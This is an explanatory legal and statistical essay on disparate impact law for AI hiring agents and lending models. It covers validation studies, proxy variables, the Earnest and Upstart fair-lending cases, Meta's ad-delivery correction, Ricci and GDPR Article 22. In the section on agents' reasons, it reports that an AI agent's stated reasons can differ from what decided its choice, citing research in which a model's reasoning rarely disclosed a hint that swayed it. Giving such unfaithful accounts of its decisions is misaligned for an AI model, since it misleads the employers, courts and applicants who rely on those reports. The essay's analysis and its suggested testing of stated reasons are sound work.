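| Standard | What the defendant must show | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| *Griggs* and *Albemarle* | A real relationship to the job, proved for tests by professional methods | Courts, under Title VII |
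| Uniform Guidelines | A validation study that meets detailed technical standards | Courts, as guidance; federal agencies until they rescind them |
| Age act | A reasonable factor other than age | Courts |
| Housing act | A policy necessary to achieve a valid interest | Courts |
| June 9 opinion | A practice that is rational, convenient or helpful | The EEOC; no court has to |

### Three ways to validate

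The Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) recognize three kinds of validation. In a criterion study, the employer shows that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance. In a content study, it shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. In a construct study, it shows that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as patience, that matters for success in the job.

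If the jobs in the hiring example consist of answering customers by chat, the employer might be able to validate the AI agent's chat interview as a sample of the work. It could not validate the résumé screen this way, because judging someone's potential from a résumé involves inferring mental traits, and the Guidelines do not allow content validation for intelligence, personality or judgment. Construct validation doesn't help much either, since the employer would have to name and define the trait and still run criterion studies. A criterion study is therefore the realistic option for a screen whose standards nobody wrote down.

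Under the Guidelines, an employer can't prove that a product is valid by citing the vendor's reputation, sales literature, testimonials or data on how many companies use it. A vendor's study can count if the people in it did substantially the same work as the employer's job requires, the evidence meets the technical standards, and the study examined fairness to each large group in the local labor market.

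### Validating an AI agent

The employer must first specify what it is testing by recording the model version, the full instructions, the tools, the cutoff and any notes the AI agent carries from one applicant to the next. The Guidelines call for "standardized conditions," which are hard to maintain if the agent rewrites its notes partway through. The simplest solution is to freeze the notes during both the study and real use.

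The next step is to choose an outcome measure, and mistakes here can go unnoticed. Supervisors' ratings may reflect the same prejudice the applicant alleges. Attendance looks more objective, but it penalizes people who take protected leave. The Guidelines require employers to check outcome measures for bias and to keep selection scores away from the people who judge performance, since a supervisor who knows that a new hire scored 95 may rate that person more highly. A newer version of this problem arises when the employer also uses an AI system to rate its staff. If the same model scores both the résumé and the work, a correlation may only show that the model gives higher scores to the same writing style in both.

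Then the employer waits for results. Suppose 200 of the people hired in the example have been in the job for six months, and supervisors who never saw the AI agent's screening scores have rated them. The correlation between score and rating, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The standard test for whether chance could explain it is:

*t* = *r* × √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²))

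With *n* = 200 and a correlation of 0.10, *t* is 0.10 × √(198 / 0.99), or about 1.4. The Guidelines generally use the 5% level, where the threshold is about 1.97, so the study fails. With a correlation of 0.30, *t* is about 4.4 and the study passes. The smallest correlation that would pass with 200 people is about 0.14.

A screen that fails may still be useful. A correlation of 0.10 among 200 people is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.24. But the employer has the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

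A screen can also pass the significance test while predicting performance poorly. With 2,000 rated employees instead of 200, a correlation of 0.10 would give a *t* of about 4.5 and pass easily, although the screen would predict performance no better. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, someone with an above-average score has about a 53% chance of being an above-average performer when the correlation is 0.10, and about 60% when it is 0.30, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The Guidelines subject a low correlation from a large study to "close review" if the selection procedure has a large adverse impact.

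The study also covers only people the employer hired, all of whom received passing scores from the AI agent. Leaving out low scorers usually makes the correlation look weaker than it is. If scores among all applicants vary twice as much as scores among the hires, a standard correction raises 0.10 to about 0.20 and 0.30 to about 0.53. An employer may report the corrected figure, but the correction depends on the pattern among the hires continuing below the cutoff. It also adds no data, so it can't make a statistically insignificant result significant.

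Group B received 140 of the 740 offers, so only about 38 of the 200 rated employees would come from it. A correlation of 0.30 among 38 people gives a *t* of about 1.9, just short of the significance threshold. The study could therefore pass overall without showing that the screen works for group B, the group it disadvantages. Under the Guidelines, a procedure is unfair if a group scores lower on it without doing correspondingly worse in the job, and larger employers should check for this when they have enough people.

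The last step is to repeat the validation study when something changes. The Guidelines set no fixed expiry date for a study, but a new model version can behave differently from its predecessor. In the name-swap tests, the direction of racial bias reversed between the oldest model Gao and colleagues tested and many of the newer ones. By the time an employer has six months of ratings, the vendor may have retired the version that produced the scores.

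The employer can partly solve this by running the new version on the stored résumés of the same 200 people and comparing the scores with the ratings it already has. This takes an afternoon instead of six months, but it must not be used to search for a favorable result. If a vendor tries 20 unrelated sets of instructions, none of which predicts anything, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant positive correlation. The Guidelines warn against relying on such chance results and recommend confirming the result on a different group of people.

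### Tests that stop at the résumé

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models without waiting for job performance data, though it answers an easier question than whether the models' choices predict performance. The researchers took 186 real job descriptions and generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified, for example because the other lacked some required skills, so they knew the right answer in advance. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time, but many of the models scored below 95%. When the two candidates were equally qualified, the models often chose one instead of declining to choose. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger, newer ones generally did better.

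*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) adds a test of whether a screening decision changes when a resume is reworded but the qualifications stay the same. Two small open models ranked candidates better than simple keyword-matching programs did, but the keyword programs changed their decisions much less often, only about 4% to 5% of the time. A screener can therefore be fairly good at recognizing qualifications and still reject someone because of how she phrased them.

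An employer could run both kinds of test on its own job postings before the AI agent rejects anyone, and a bad result would be a good reason not to deploy it. A good result would not validate the agent in the legal sense, because these experiments did not measure how anyone performed on the job. The tests also treat a good candidate as one who fits the posting, so a model that always preferred diploma holders would have scored perfectly on Duke Power's posting.

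### Accuracy that comes from a proxy

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in 2016 that business necessity might offer little protection against data mining, because data mining is designed to find patterns that predict the outcome the employer cares about. A vendor that can show a good correlation therefore seems to have a defense, although the correlation can come entirely from group membership.

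Suppose a second employer hires 100 people from each group, and its supervisors rate 70 people in group A and 30 in group B as good. Its AI agent gives high scores to 80 people in group A and 20 in group B, but within each group the scores are unrelated to the ratings.

| | High scorers rated good | Low scorers rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Group B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
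| Everyone | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

The overall correlation is 0.24 and *t* is about 3.5, so the study passes comfortably. Yet the score contains no information about an individual beyond a guess at her group. If the supervisors' ratings are biased, the study shows only that the AI agent's scores reproduce the bias. If the ratings are fair, the employer is still judging people by the average of their group, which the Supreme Court rejected for pensions in *Manhart*. *Manhart* was a disparate treatment case, but a judge would still be unlikely to call such a score job related.

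The applicant's expert should calculate the correlation between score and job performance within each group as well as overall. In practice, most scores will partly reflect skill and partly reflect neighborhoods, schools or career gaps. Title VII doesn't require the employer to explain why a score predicts performance. If the score predicts performance within both groups, the employer will probably establish business necessity, and the applicant will have to look for another version that works as well with a smaller disparity.

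The defense is harder to use against a disability claim. A study may show that fast typists perform better on average, but that is weak evidence about an applicant whose condition slows her typing and who could do the job well with dictation software.

### Earnest and the school default rate

Lenders have a clearer outcome to predict, since a borrower either repays or doesn't. But a variable can predict default without being necessary, as a Massachusetts settlement illustrates.

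Earnest Operations, a student loan company, used automated models to decide who got loans and at what rate. According to *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a state attorney general announced on July 10, 2025, that the company would pay $2.5 million to settle claims that its lending broke fair lending and consumer protection law. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them or on any business necessity defense.

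The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes a model that scored applicants for student loan refinancing. Until September 2017, one of its inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a school's former students default. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to get worse scores. Employees chose the model's variables and weights because they thought these would predict default, and the company had no firm procedure for checking whether they did. The company also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact, and it built a later model partly to copy the earlier one's decisions.

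It is easy to believe that a school's default rate predicts default. Whether a lender needs it depends on what else the lender knows. Take an invented lender with 12,000 borrowers, half of them from schools with high default rates:

| | Lower-income borrowers who default | Higher-income borrowers who default | All borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-default schools | 320 of 4,000 (8%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 360 of 6,000 (6%) |
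| Other schools | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 180 of 6,000 (3%) |

Borrowers from the high-default schools are twice as likely to default as other borrowers, so a borrower's school would pass a test that required only prediction. But among people with similar incomes, the school makes no difference to the default rate. If a lender already knows each applicant's income, adding the school doesn't improve its predictions, and it penalizes borrowers with good salaries who attended a high-default school.

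Real data would rarely be this tidy, and the school might still improve predictions after accounting for income, debts and payment history. A lender can find out by building the model with and without the variable and comparing how well each version predicts defaults on loans it hasn't seen. Reporting only the 6% and the 3% shows that the variable is relevant, but to show that it is needed, the lender has to report how much accuracy it would lose by dropping it. In this example it would lose none. If it would lose a little, a judge has to decide whether that is enough to justify using the variable, and under the June 9 opinion's approach to job discrimination, almost any gain would be enough.

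Until June 2023, Earnest also had a rule that automatically rejected every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before assessing their ability to repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked discriminating by national origin. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status, and a lender has a legitimate concern about collecting from someone who may have to leave the country. That concern could justify asking how long a visa lasts or requiring a co-signer, but it is a weaker justification for rejecting a doctor with years left on her visa without looking at her income.

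Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the rule, the school default rate and a school ranking variable. It must test its models for discrimination every year and after events such as an update or a credible employee complaint. It must also keep an inventory of each model's training data, settings and dates of use, and save records of individual decisions for four years. An internal team with a named head oversees all this. An employer could use much of this list as a checklist for an AI agent, since the employer would need these records to prove its defense.

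### Criteria nobody chose

In 2018 an employment lawyer, Mark Girouard, described an audit of a résumé-screening tool that one of his clients was considering. The tool's two strongest predictors of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. The client didn't use the tool.

If the employer in the hiring example makes a similar discovery after rejecting people, it can still offer a defense. Under Title VII, the defense depends on whether the practice is job related, not on whether the employer understood it at the time. The mill in *Albemarle* did its study only as the trial approached, and the Supreme Court rejected the study mainly because it was flawed. A criterion study doesn't require knowing how the screen works, so an employer could in principle validate a screen it can't explain.

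An employer that doesn't know what criterion an AI agent used can't validate it by showing that it is a sample of the work or that it measures a trait the employer has defined. The employer might rely on *Watson*, where four justices wrote that employers need not always produce formal validation studies, particularly for subjective judgments. But those justices expected an employer to explain why its way of judging people made sense for the job. A supervisor can explain that she wanted someone calm with customers, but nobody can give that kind of explanation for a hidden standard that no person held.

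Under the Guidelines, an employer whose unscored procedure has an adverse impact should remove the impact, turn the procedure into a scored one and validate it, or find some other lawful justification. An AI agent that would otherwise answer only yes or no should therefore give scores from the start, because without them the employer will have little to validate if someone sues.

The June 9 standard would give an employer with a hidden criterion only limited help. A résumé screen would start with a presumption in its favor, but a preference for lacrosse players named Jared looks like the kind of arbitrary barrier that even the Office of Legal Counsel would prohibit. The employer's lawyers would have to argue that the screen as a whole was rational, and that defense could fail if the judge examined its individual criteria.

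### The reasons an AI agent gives

Luna, the AI agent that ran the San Francisco shop, gave lack of retail experience as its reason for rejecting one candidate. An AI agent's explanation can differ from what determined its decision, so a judge should be cautious if an employer presents thousands of such explanations as proof that its agent used sensible criteria.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, this happened at Earnest even without a language model. Lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. Earnest's employees picked the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times omitted some of the school variables affecting the scores, so they chose another reason. Later, a model generated the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application without being able to see how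 it had decided.

Researchers can test a language model's explanations directly. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the team checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may mention such influences more often, and quiz questions differ from job applications, but the same method can be used on an AI agent that screens applicants. If the agent gives a lack of retail experience as its reason for a rejection, the expert can add two years of shop work to the application and run it again several times. If the agent still rejects the applicant, the stated reason did not decide the case.

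To support a defense, an AI agent's reason for rejecting people must be relevant to the job as well as true. If the agent really did reject people for lacking retail experience, the employer would still have to show that retail experience matters in the job.

### Whether the employer must justify deciding without a person

The employer has to justify whatever practice the applicant has shown to cause the disparity. If she proves that the screen caused it, the employer must defend the screen but doesn't have to show that deciding without a human was necessary.

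An applicant who wants the employer to justify the lack of human review must first prove that it affected the outcome. One experiment suggests this will be difficult. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated, racially biased AI systems. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

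If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer would naturally cite speed, cost and consistency as its reasons for leaving humans out of the decision. These are real business interests, but they have no bearing on who can do the job, and Title VII requires a practice to be "job related for the position in question." That phrase was written for tests and qualifications and is a poor fit for a decision about whether to use human reviewers. A court that took it literally would reject savings on recruiters' time as a defense, while one that followed the June 9 opinion would accept them immediately.

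Removing human review also affects the proof an employer needs for the screen itself. Under the Guidelines, the evidence has to support the way the employer uses a procedure, so a study that supports a pass/fail test may not support ranking people. The Guidelines also call for close review when an employer relies solely on one instrument that relates to only one of many duties. A vendor may have validated its AI agent as an aid to recruiters who also read the résumés and met the candidates. An employer that uses the same agent to make the whole decision can't assume that the vendor's study covers that use.

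## Finding a less discriminatory alternative

Suppose the employer in the hiring example proves business necessity by showing that the AI agent's screening scores correlate at 0.30 with later job ratings. The applicant can still win if she shows that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

This step was of little use to plaintiffs challenging human judgment. As Kim and Eisler point out, nobody can redesign how a manager thinks, so plaintiffs had no specific substitute to propose. When software makes the decision, a plaintiff's expert can remove an input, retrain the model on different data or try a simpler one, then measure how each change affects accuracy and the disparity.

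### Many models, similar accuracy

Researchers call it model multiplicity when many different models can do a task about equally well. It arises because models make mistakes. Two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly can disagree on as many as 40% of them, because each can be wrong about a different 20%.

Equally accurate screens can also differ in which groups their mistakes affect. Suppose two groups have the same number of applicants, and 100 in each would do the job well. Two screens each reject everyone who would do the job badly, but also wrongly reject 40 of the 200 who would do it well. If one screen wrongly rejects 10 people in group A and 30 in group B, it passes 90 and 70, for an impact ratio of 0.78. If the other wrongly rejects 20 in each group, its ratio is 1.0.

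In the law review article *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* and in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and her co-authors argue that a company can hardly call its model necessary if an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity is available. They would therefore make a reasonable search for alternatives part of the employer's defense. The employer can search much more easily than the plaintiff because it has the system, the applications and the job ratings. But Title VII makes the plaintiff prove the alternative, and a court may be unwilling to shift that burden.

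*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that various federal and state agencies had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives while developing their algorithms. The federal agencies have since mostly abandoned disparate impact, so the pressure to do so now comes from states and private plaintiffs.

Multiplicity also has limits. If 20% of group A's applicants and 17% of group B's would be good at a job, a perfect screen would have an impact ratio of 0.85. Any screen with a higher ratio would have to reject a good candidate or accept a poor one. Banks and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes that an alternative could avoid. They add that a model can satisfy one measure of fairness, such as equal selection rates, while failing another, such as equal error rates. A plaintiff's proposed alternative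 may therefore reduce one disparity but create another.

An apparent improvement can also be luck. Suppose the employer tries 20 versions of its AI agent, all equally expected to give group B 140 of the 740 offers. The number would vary by about 11 from version to version. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 would typically give group B about 160 offers, and the impact ratio would seem to have risen from 0.70 to 0.83. With the next round of applicants, it would fall back to 0.70. As with a validation study, the employer has to confirm the result on applications not used in the search.

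### Upstart and its monitor

Banks and investors make personal loans through Upstart, a platform that uses machine learning and unusual data such as a borrower's education. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could penalize graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but later agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

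Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, the level at which the monitor began looking for alternatives. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search. The steps would suit most lending models:

1. Choose the measure of accuracy and decide how much worse an alternative may be. Upstart already had an error score that covered both defaults and early repayments, and a lower score was better.
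2. Generate candidates. The monitor used an optimization program to try many combinations of Upstart's variables, and also adjusted the settings that govern how the model learns.
3. Measure each candidate's error on borrowers left out of its training, and its disparities for every group.
4. Discard candidates that create a substantial new disparity for another group, worsen an existing one, or predict much less accurately for one group.
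5. Test the survivors on loans from a later period.

The difficult choice in step 1 is how close an alternative's error score must be to the existing model's. The monitor divided the borrowers into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested on every part. The average error score had a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor presumed that an alternative within 10 points of the existing model's score would serve Upstart's needs as well.

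Many candidates failed. The monitor examined two closely. Model 2 raised approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants but was 4.8 points worse than the existing model. Model 4 raised them further, bringing every group above the 90% line, but was 15.3 points worse. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults as well as the existing model. Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished, so nobody adopted either alternative.

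Upstart accepted most of the monitor's advice, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). It adopted the 90% line and the rules protecting other groups, and improved its testing before each model update, but it rejected the 10-point allowance. Upstart compares the two models directly on the same borrowers and wants evidence that the alternative is no less accurate. Its funding comes from lenders and investors, who care a great deal about accuracy.

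Upstart has the better statistical argument. A model that is consistently 4.8 points worse than another is less accurate, even if both models' scores move by 10 points from one test to the next.

The monitor's better argument about whether the difference matters comes from a separate experiment, in which it trained an ordinary model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the ordinary model on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The experiment was flawed, though, because the monitor had used data from as late as 2021 to decide which variables to drop, which may have helped the alternative.

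The financial effects were also less clear than the error scores. Under Model 2, Upstart would have earned more in fees, because about 3.7% more applicants would have accepted loans. Lenders and investors might have expected about 3.6% less profit, but that estimate assumes the existing model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor doubted. A court might well treat a 3.6% drop in profit as a real loss.

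Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative had to perform as well as the existing model, lenders would rarely if ever adopt one, and the testing would become "window-dressing." Lenders have already tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on their chosen measure, and in the firm's experience an alternative usually gives up a little accuracy. Upstart says its new method can substantially reduce approval disparities, but Relman Colfax didn't check this claim. Citing the method's operating costs, Upstart planned to use it mainly when the impact ratio falls below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90.

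### Searching for a better AI agent

With an AI agent, the employer can often change the system without retraining a model, because much of its behavior depends on how someone set it up. Each part of the setup is something to vary:

| What to vary | Example in the hiring example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Remove "prefer a steady work history" | The model may have the same preference without being told |
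| Information shown | Hide the dates of career breaks | The AI agent may guess what it can't see |
| Order of steps | Ask job-related questions before reading the résumé | The stored applications can't show how people would have answered |
| Threshold | Interview people with somewhat lower scores | More interviews to run |
| Tools | Turn off web searches about applicants | The AI agent may lose useful facts as well |

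Hiding information needs particular care because it can widen a disparity. The economists Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 invented job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City and found that laws against asking about criminal records on application forms widened the racial gap in callbacks. Employers who could no longer see a record apparently used race to guess who had one. An AI agent that can't see career breaks might similarly use sex to guess who has taken one.

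To search properly, the employer would freeze the current version and run it several times on the stored applications to measure how much the results vary when nothing changes. It would then change one thing at a time, combine the changes that help, and test the best combination on applications it had set aside. It would also compare each version's scores with the job ratings it already has, as it would after a model update. To test changes to the chat interview, it would need to assign some new applicants at random to the revised version.

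Computing costs are a weak excuse for not searching for an alternative. Running 20 versions of the agent five times each on 4,000 applications takes 400,000 screenings. At an assumed two cents each, that costs $8,000, which is little for an employer hiring 740 people. Reliable performance ratings are harder to get, but the employer needs them anyway to defend the agent.

Automation also makes some alternatives cheaper. The original screen passed 50% of group A and 40% of group B. If scores follow similar bell curves in both groups, a lower cutoff that passed 70% of group A would pass about 61% of group B, raising the impact ratio at the screen from 0.80 to 0.87. The employer would have to interview about 800 more people. That could take human interviewers weeks, but an AI agent can do it at little cost. This low cost, the employer's main reason for automating, would weaken its argument that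 it can't afford a wider screen.

### Is 0.29 as good as 0.30?

Suppose the search ends with a version that interviews more people and doesn't receive the dates of career breaks. It makes 740 offers, the same number as the original.

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to group A | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 570 of 3,000 (19%) |
| Offers to group B | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
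| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| z-score | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Correlation with job ratings | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The gap between the groups falls from six percentage points to two, and chance could explain the remaining gap. If the 20 versions were identical, there would be only about a 6% chance of finding this improvement among them by luck, but a test on new applications would still be worthwhile.

Courts disagree about how well the revised version must serve the employer's goals. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be "equally effective" in achieving them. Congress later told courts to follow the law as it stood the day before that decision, but four justices had used almost the same words in *Watson* a year earlier. The older *Albemarle* decision required only that another device would "also serve" the employer's legitimate interest. Relman Colfax collected later rulings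 and found that courts use several formulas, sometimes in the same opinion. One federal trial court read "equally effective" to mean "equivalent, comparable, or commensurate, rather than identical."

With 200 rated employees, there is too little data to tell whether the two versions differ in accuracy. The standard error of the correlation is about 0.065, so 0.29 is well within the range the monitor allowed Upstart. Upstart's direct comparison wouldn't detect a difference either, if the two versions give most people similar scores. With 20,000 rated employees, it probably would. The revised version, though no worse than before, would then fail a strict test because the employer had collected more data.

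The lost 0.01 is a small sacrifice for 30 more offers to group B. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the original screen, about 597 of every 1,000 people with above-average scores would turn out to be above-average performers under the original version, compared with about 594 under the revised one. A judge who accepts comparable alternatives should accept this one, but a judge who adopts the June 9 opinion, under which an alternative must work equally well, might not.

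The employer's best objection is that all 200 rated employees were hired through the original version, so nobody has rated the additional people the revised version would choose. Lenders have the same problem, since they don't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The employer could hire some people through the revised version and compare their ratings after six months, but the court trial may be over by then.

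The applicant must also show that the employer refuses the alternative. An employer that hears about the revised version and keeps using the original has plainly refused it. Her argument is harder if nobody proposed an alternative until the lawsuit, or if the employer adopts one as soon as her expert presents it.

### Meta corrects a running system

A company can also leave its model alone and correct the results as they come in. Meta agreed to do this in the 2022 settlement over Facebook's housing ads. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta stopped using one of its advertising tools for housing ads, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and built the Variance Reduction System.

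The system compares everybody eligible to see an ad with the people Facebook shows it to. If men make up half of the eligible audience but get only 40% of the showings, the gap is 10%, the share of showings that would have to move from women to men. The system takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. Facebook chooses each ad by an automated auction, so when a gap opens, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reach more of one group or fewer of another.

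*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), by Meta's then vice president of civil rights, described the system's launch. Meta first applied the system to American housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads that October. For housing ads shown at least 300 times, the settlement required Meta to keep the gap by estimated race within 10% for 80.1% of the ads. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed compliance, found in one report that 81.3% of the ads met this limit, and it confirmed that Meta also met its targets from May to August 2024. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent.

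Guidehouse worked from figures that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They bought 36 pairs of identical ads and labeled one ad in each pair as housing, which switched the correction on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the gap was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it, usually below 5%.

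On average, the corrected ads also reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, the correction reduced the number of people reached in both groups. Imana and colleagues call this leveling down, and it is possible because the settlement set no minimum for the total audience. The settlement also counted showings instead of people, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. The revised version in the hiring example avoids leveling down because the total stays at 740 offers.

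Extending the correction to job and credit ads had much less effect. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60% to 65% Black without the correction, about 43% to 44% Black when the ad was labeled as housing, and still 55% to 60% Black when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. Meta had legally binding targets only for housing.

The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. There is little public information about what Meta has done with the system since then. If Meta still runs it for housing ads, it does so by choice. Its voluntary use of the system for job and credit ads is not an encouraging precedent.

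### When a correction is itself discrimination

Meta's system doesn't receive any individual user's race or sex when it adjusts a bid. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the result is the same as if it had used those traits directly. A person who loses out because of such an adjustment might sue for intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that a white or male plaintiff has the same burden of proof as anyone else.

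The main precedent is *Ricci*. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Black candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, and the city could not have promoted any of them to the positions then open. After weeks of public argument, the city threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four.

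The Court held that an employer may not take such a step because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven's examinations produced a large disparity, but the majority thought they were job related. A union contract set the written test at 60% of the score and the oral test at 40%. A different weighting would have let the city consider some Black candidates, but the city had no good evidence that this alternative would have picked equally good officers. A recorded search for alternatives, with accuracy figures for each one, could supply the kind of evidence New Haven lacked.

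The Court added that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. Timing therefore matters. If the employer in the hiring example compares several versions before launch and picks the one with the smaller disparity, no applicant has yet gained or lost an offer. If it sees the 0.70 ratio after sending its 740 offers, withdraws them and runs the revised version, it will be in New Haven's position or a worse one. An AI agent's decisions also vary between runs, so some people in both groups would lose their offers only because of that variation.

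Many employers take applications all year and so fall between these cases. Such an employer might see the disparity in March and switch to the revised version in April, leaving the March offers in place. That looks more like designing the next test than discarding the last one. Banks and colleagues mention a narrow reading of *Ricci* that would help the employer, because the firefighters had studied for months for a test the city then discarded, while nobody prepares for a particular version of an AI agent. Adjusting the system every day to keep the totals balanced, as Meta did, would be much harder to defend in hiring.

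The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer can't give group B a lower passing score, however good its reasons. Using race during development is less clearly unlawful. A developer may need applicants' race to measure a disparity. It may also use race to train a model, for instance by giving some past cases more weight, and then deploy the model without giving it anyone's race. With an AI agent, the developer can do the equivalent by comparing group totals under different prompts and choosing among them. By contrast, a prompt that tells the agent to favor group B would bring race into every live decision.

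Ho and Xiang expected courts to treat most of these corrections as affirmative action. They doubted that such distinctions would help, because even a correction made only in training gives race a numerical weight. They thought it would be safer to rely on cases about public contracts, which sometimes let governments favor minority businesses to remedy the governments' own past discrimination. Under that approach, a developer would have to trace a disparity to discrimination by the organization using the model, and correct no more than that. An employer that rents a vendor's AI agent could rarely prove that link.

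Pauline Kim, one of Black's co-authors, argued in 2022 that a court should ask whether a correction discriminates against anyone before asking whether it is justified affirmative action. Calling the correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral and that the people it favored had a right to its results. Model multiplicity supports her argument. If several versions of a model predict performance equally well, the 30 people in group A who would get offers only under the original version had no better claim to them than the 30 in group B who would get them under the revised one. The argument is weaker when a developer keeps adjusting a model until it reaches a chosen racial ratio, and weaker still if accuracy also falls.

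*Callais* concerned voting districts, but it makes Ho and Xiang's prediction more likely to come true. Banks and colleagues describe an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model's results and either retrains the model on reweighted data or switches to a slightly less accurate one with a smaller gap. They think a court following *Ricci* could call either step discrimination, and that after *Callais* only an effort to counter intentional discrimination might justify it. The employer could then face a disparate impact claim for keeping the original model and a disparate treatment claim for replacing it.

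Correcting for age or disability carries much less risk. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't stop employers from favoring older workers over younger ones, and the Americans with Disabilities Act rules out claims of discrimination for lacking a disability. An employer that finds its AI agent marking down 58-year-olds or slow typists can change the system, even halfway through a hiring round, with little risk of a lawsuit from the applicants the system used to favor.

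## Deciding whether to put a person back into the process

The employer in the hiring example could also respond to the disparity by having recruiters make the decisions again. American disparate impact law does not require this or treat the employer more favorably for it. A court compares selection rates, and an impact ratio of 0.70 needs the same justification whether recruiters or an AI agent produced it. European data protection law, by contrast, restricts decisions that software makes alone, even if they are accurate and treat every group equally.

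### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

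A company can let software decide alone in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. So an employer that qualifies on either ground could let an AI agent reject thousands of applicants and provide human review only to those who ask.

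Guidelines that European data protection regulators finalized in 2018 say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token review doesn't count. The guidelines also say that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one opening may need software to produce a shortlist. The employer in the hiring example, with 4,000 applications for hundreds of jobs, has a weaker case for using it.

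Article 22 overlaps only partly with discrimination law. It restricts automated decisions based on race, religion or health, but that list omits sex and age. Article 22 also does not apply when an employer's recruiters properly review every file, however large the disparity, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on the law of indirect discrimination.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions, as Workday says of employers.

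In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice did not accept that answer. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court held that producing a score with such a determining role is itself a "decision" under Article 22, so the agency needs one of the three exceptions. Otherwise the bank would owe an explanation it couldn't give, and the agency, which knew how the score worked, would owe none. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody complains. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret the article.

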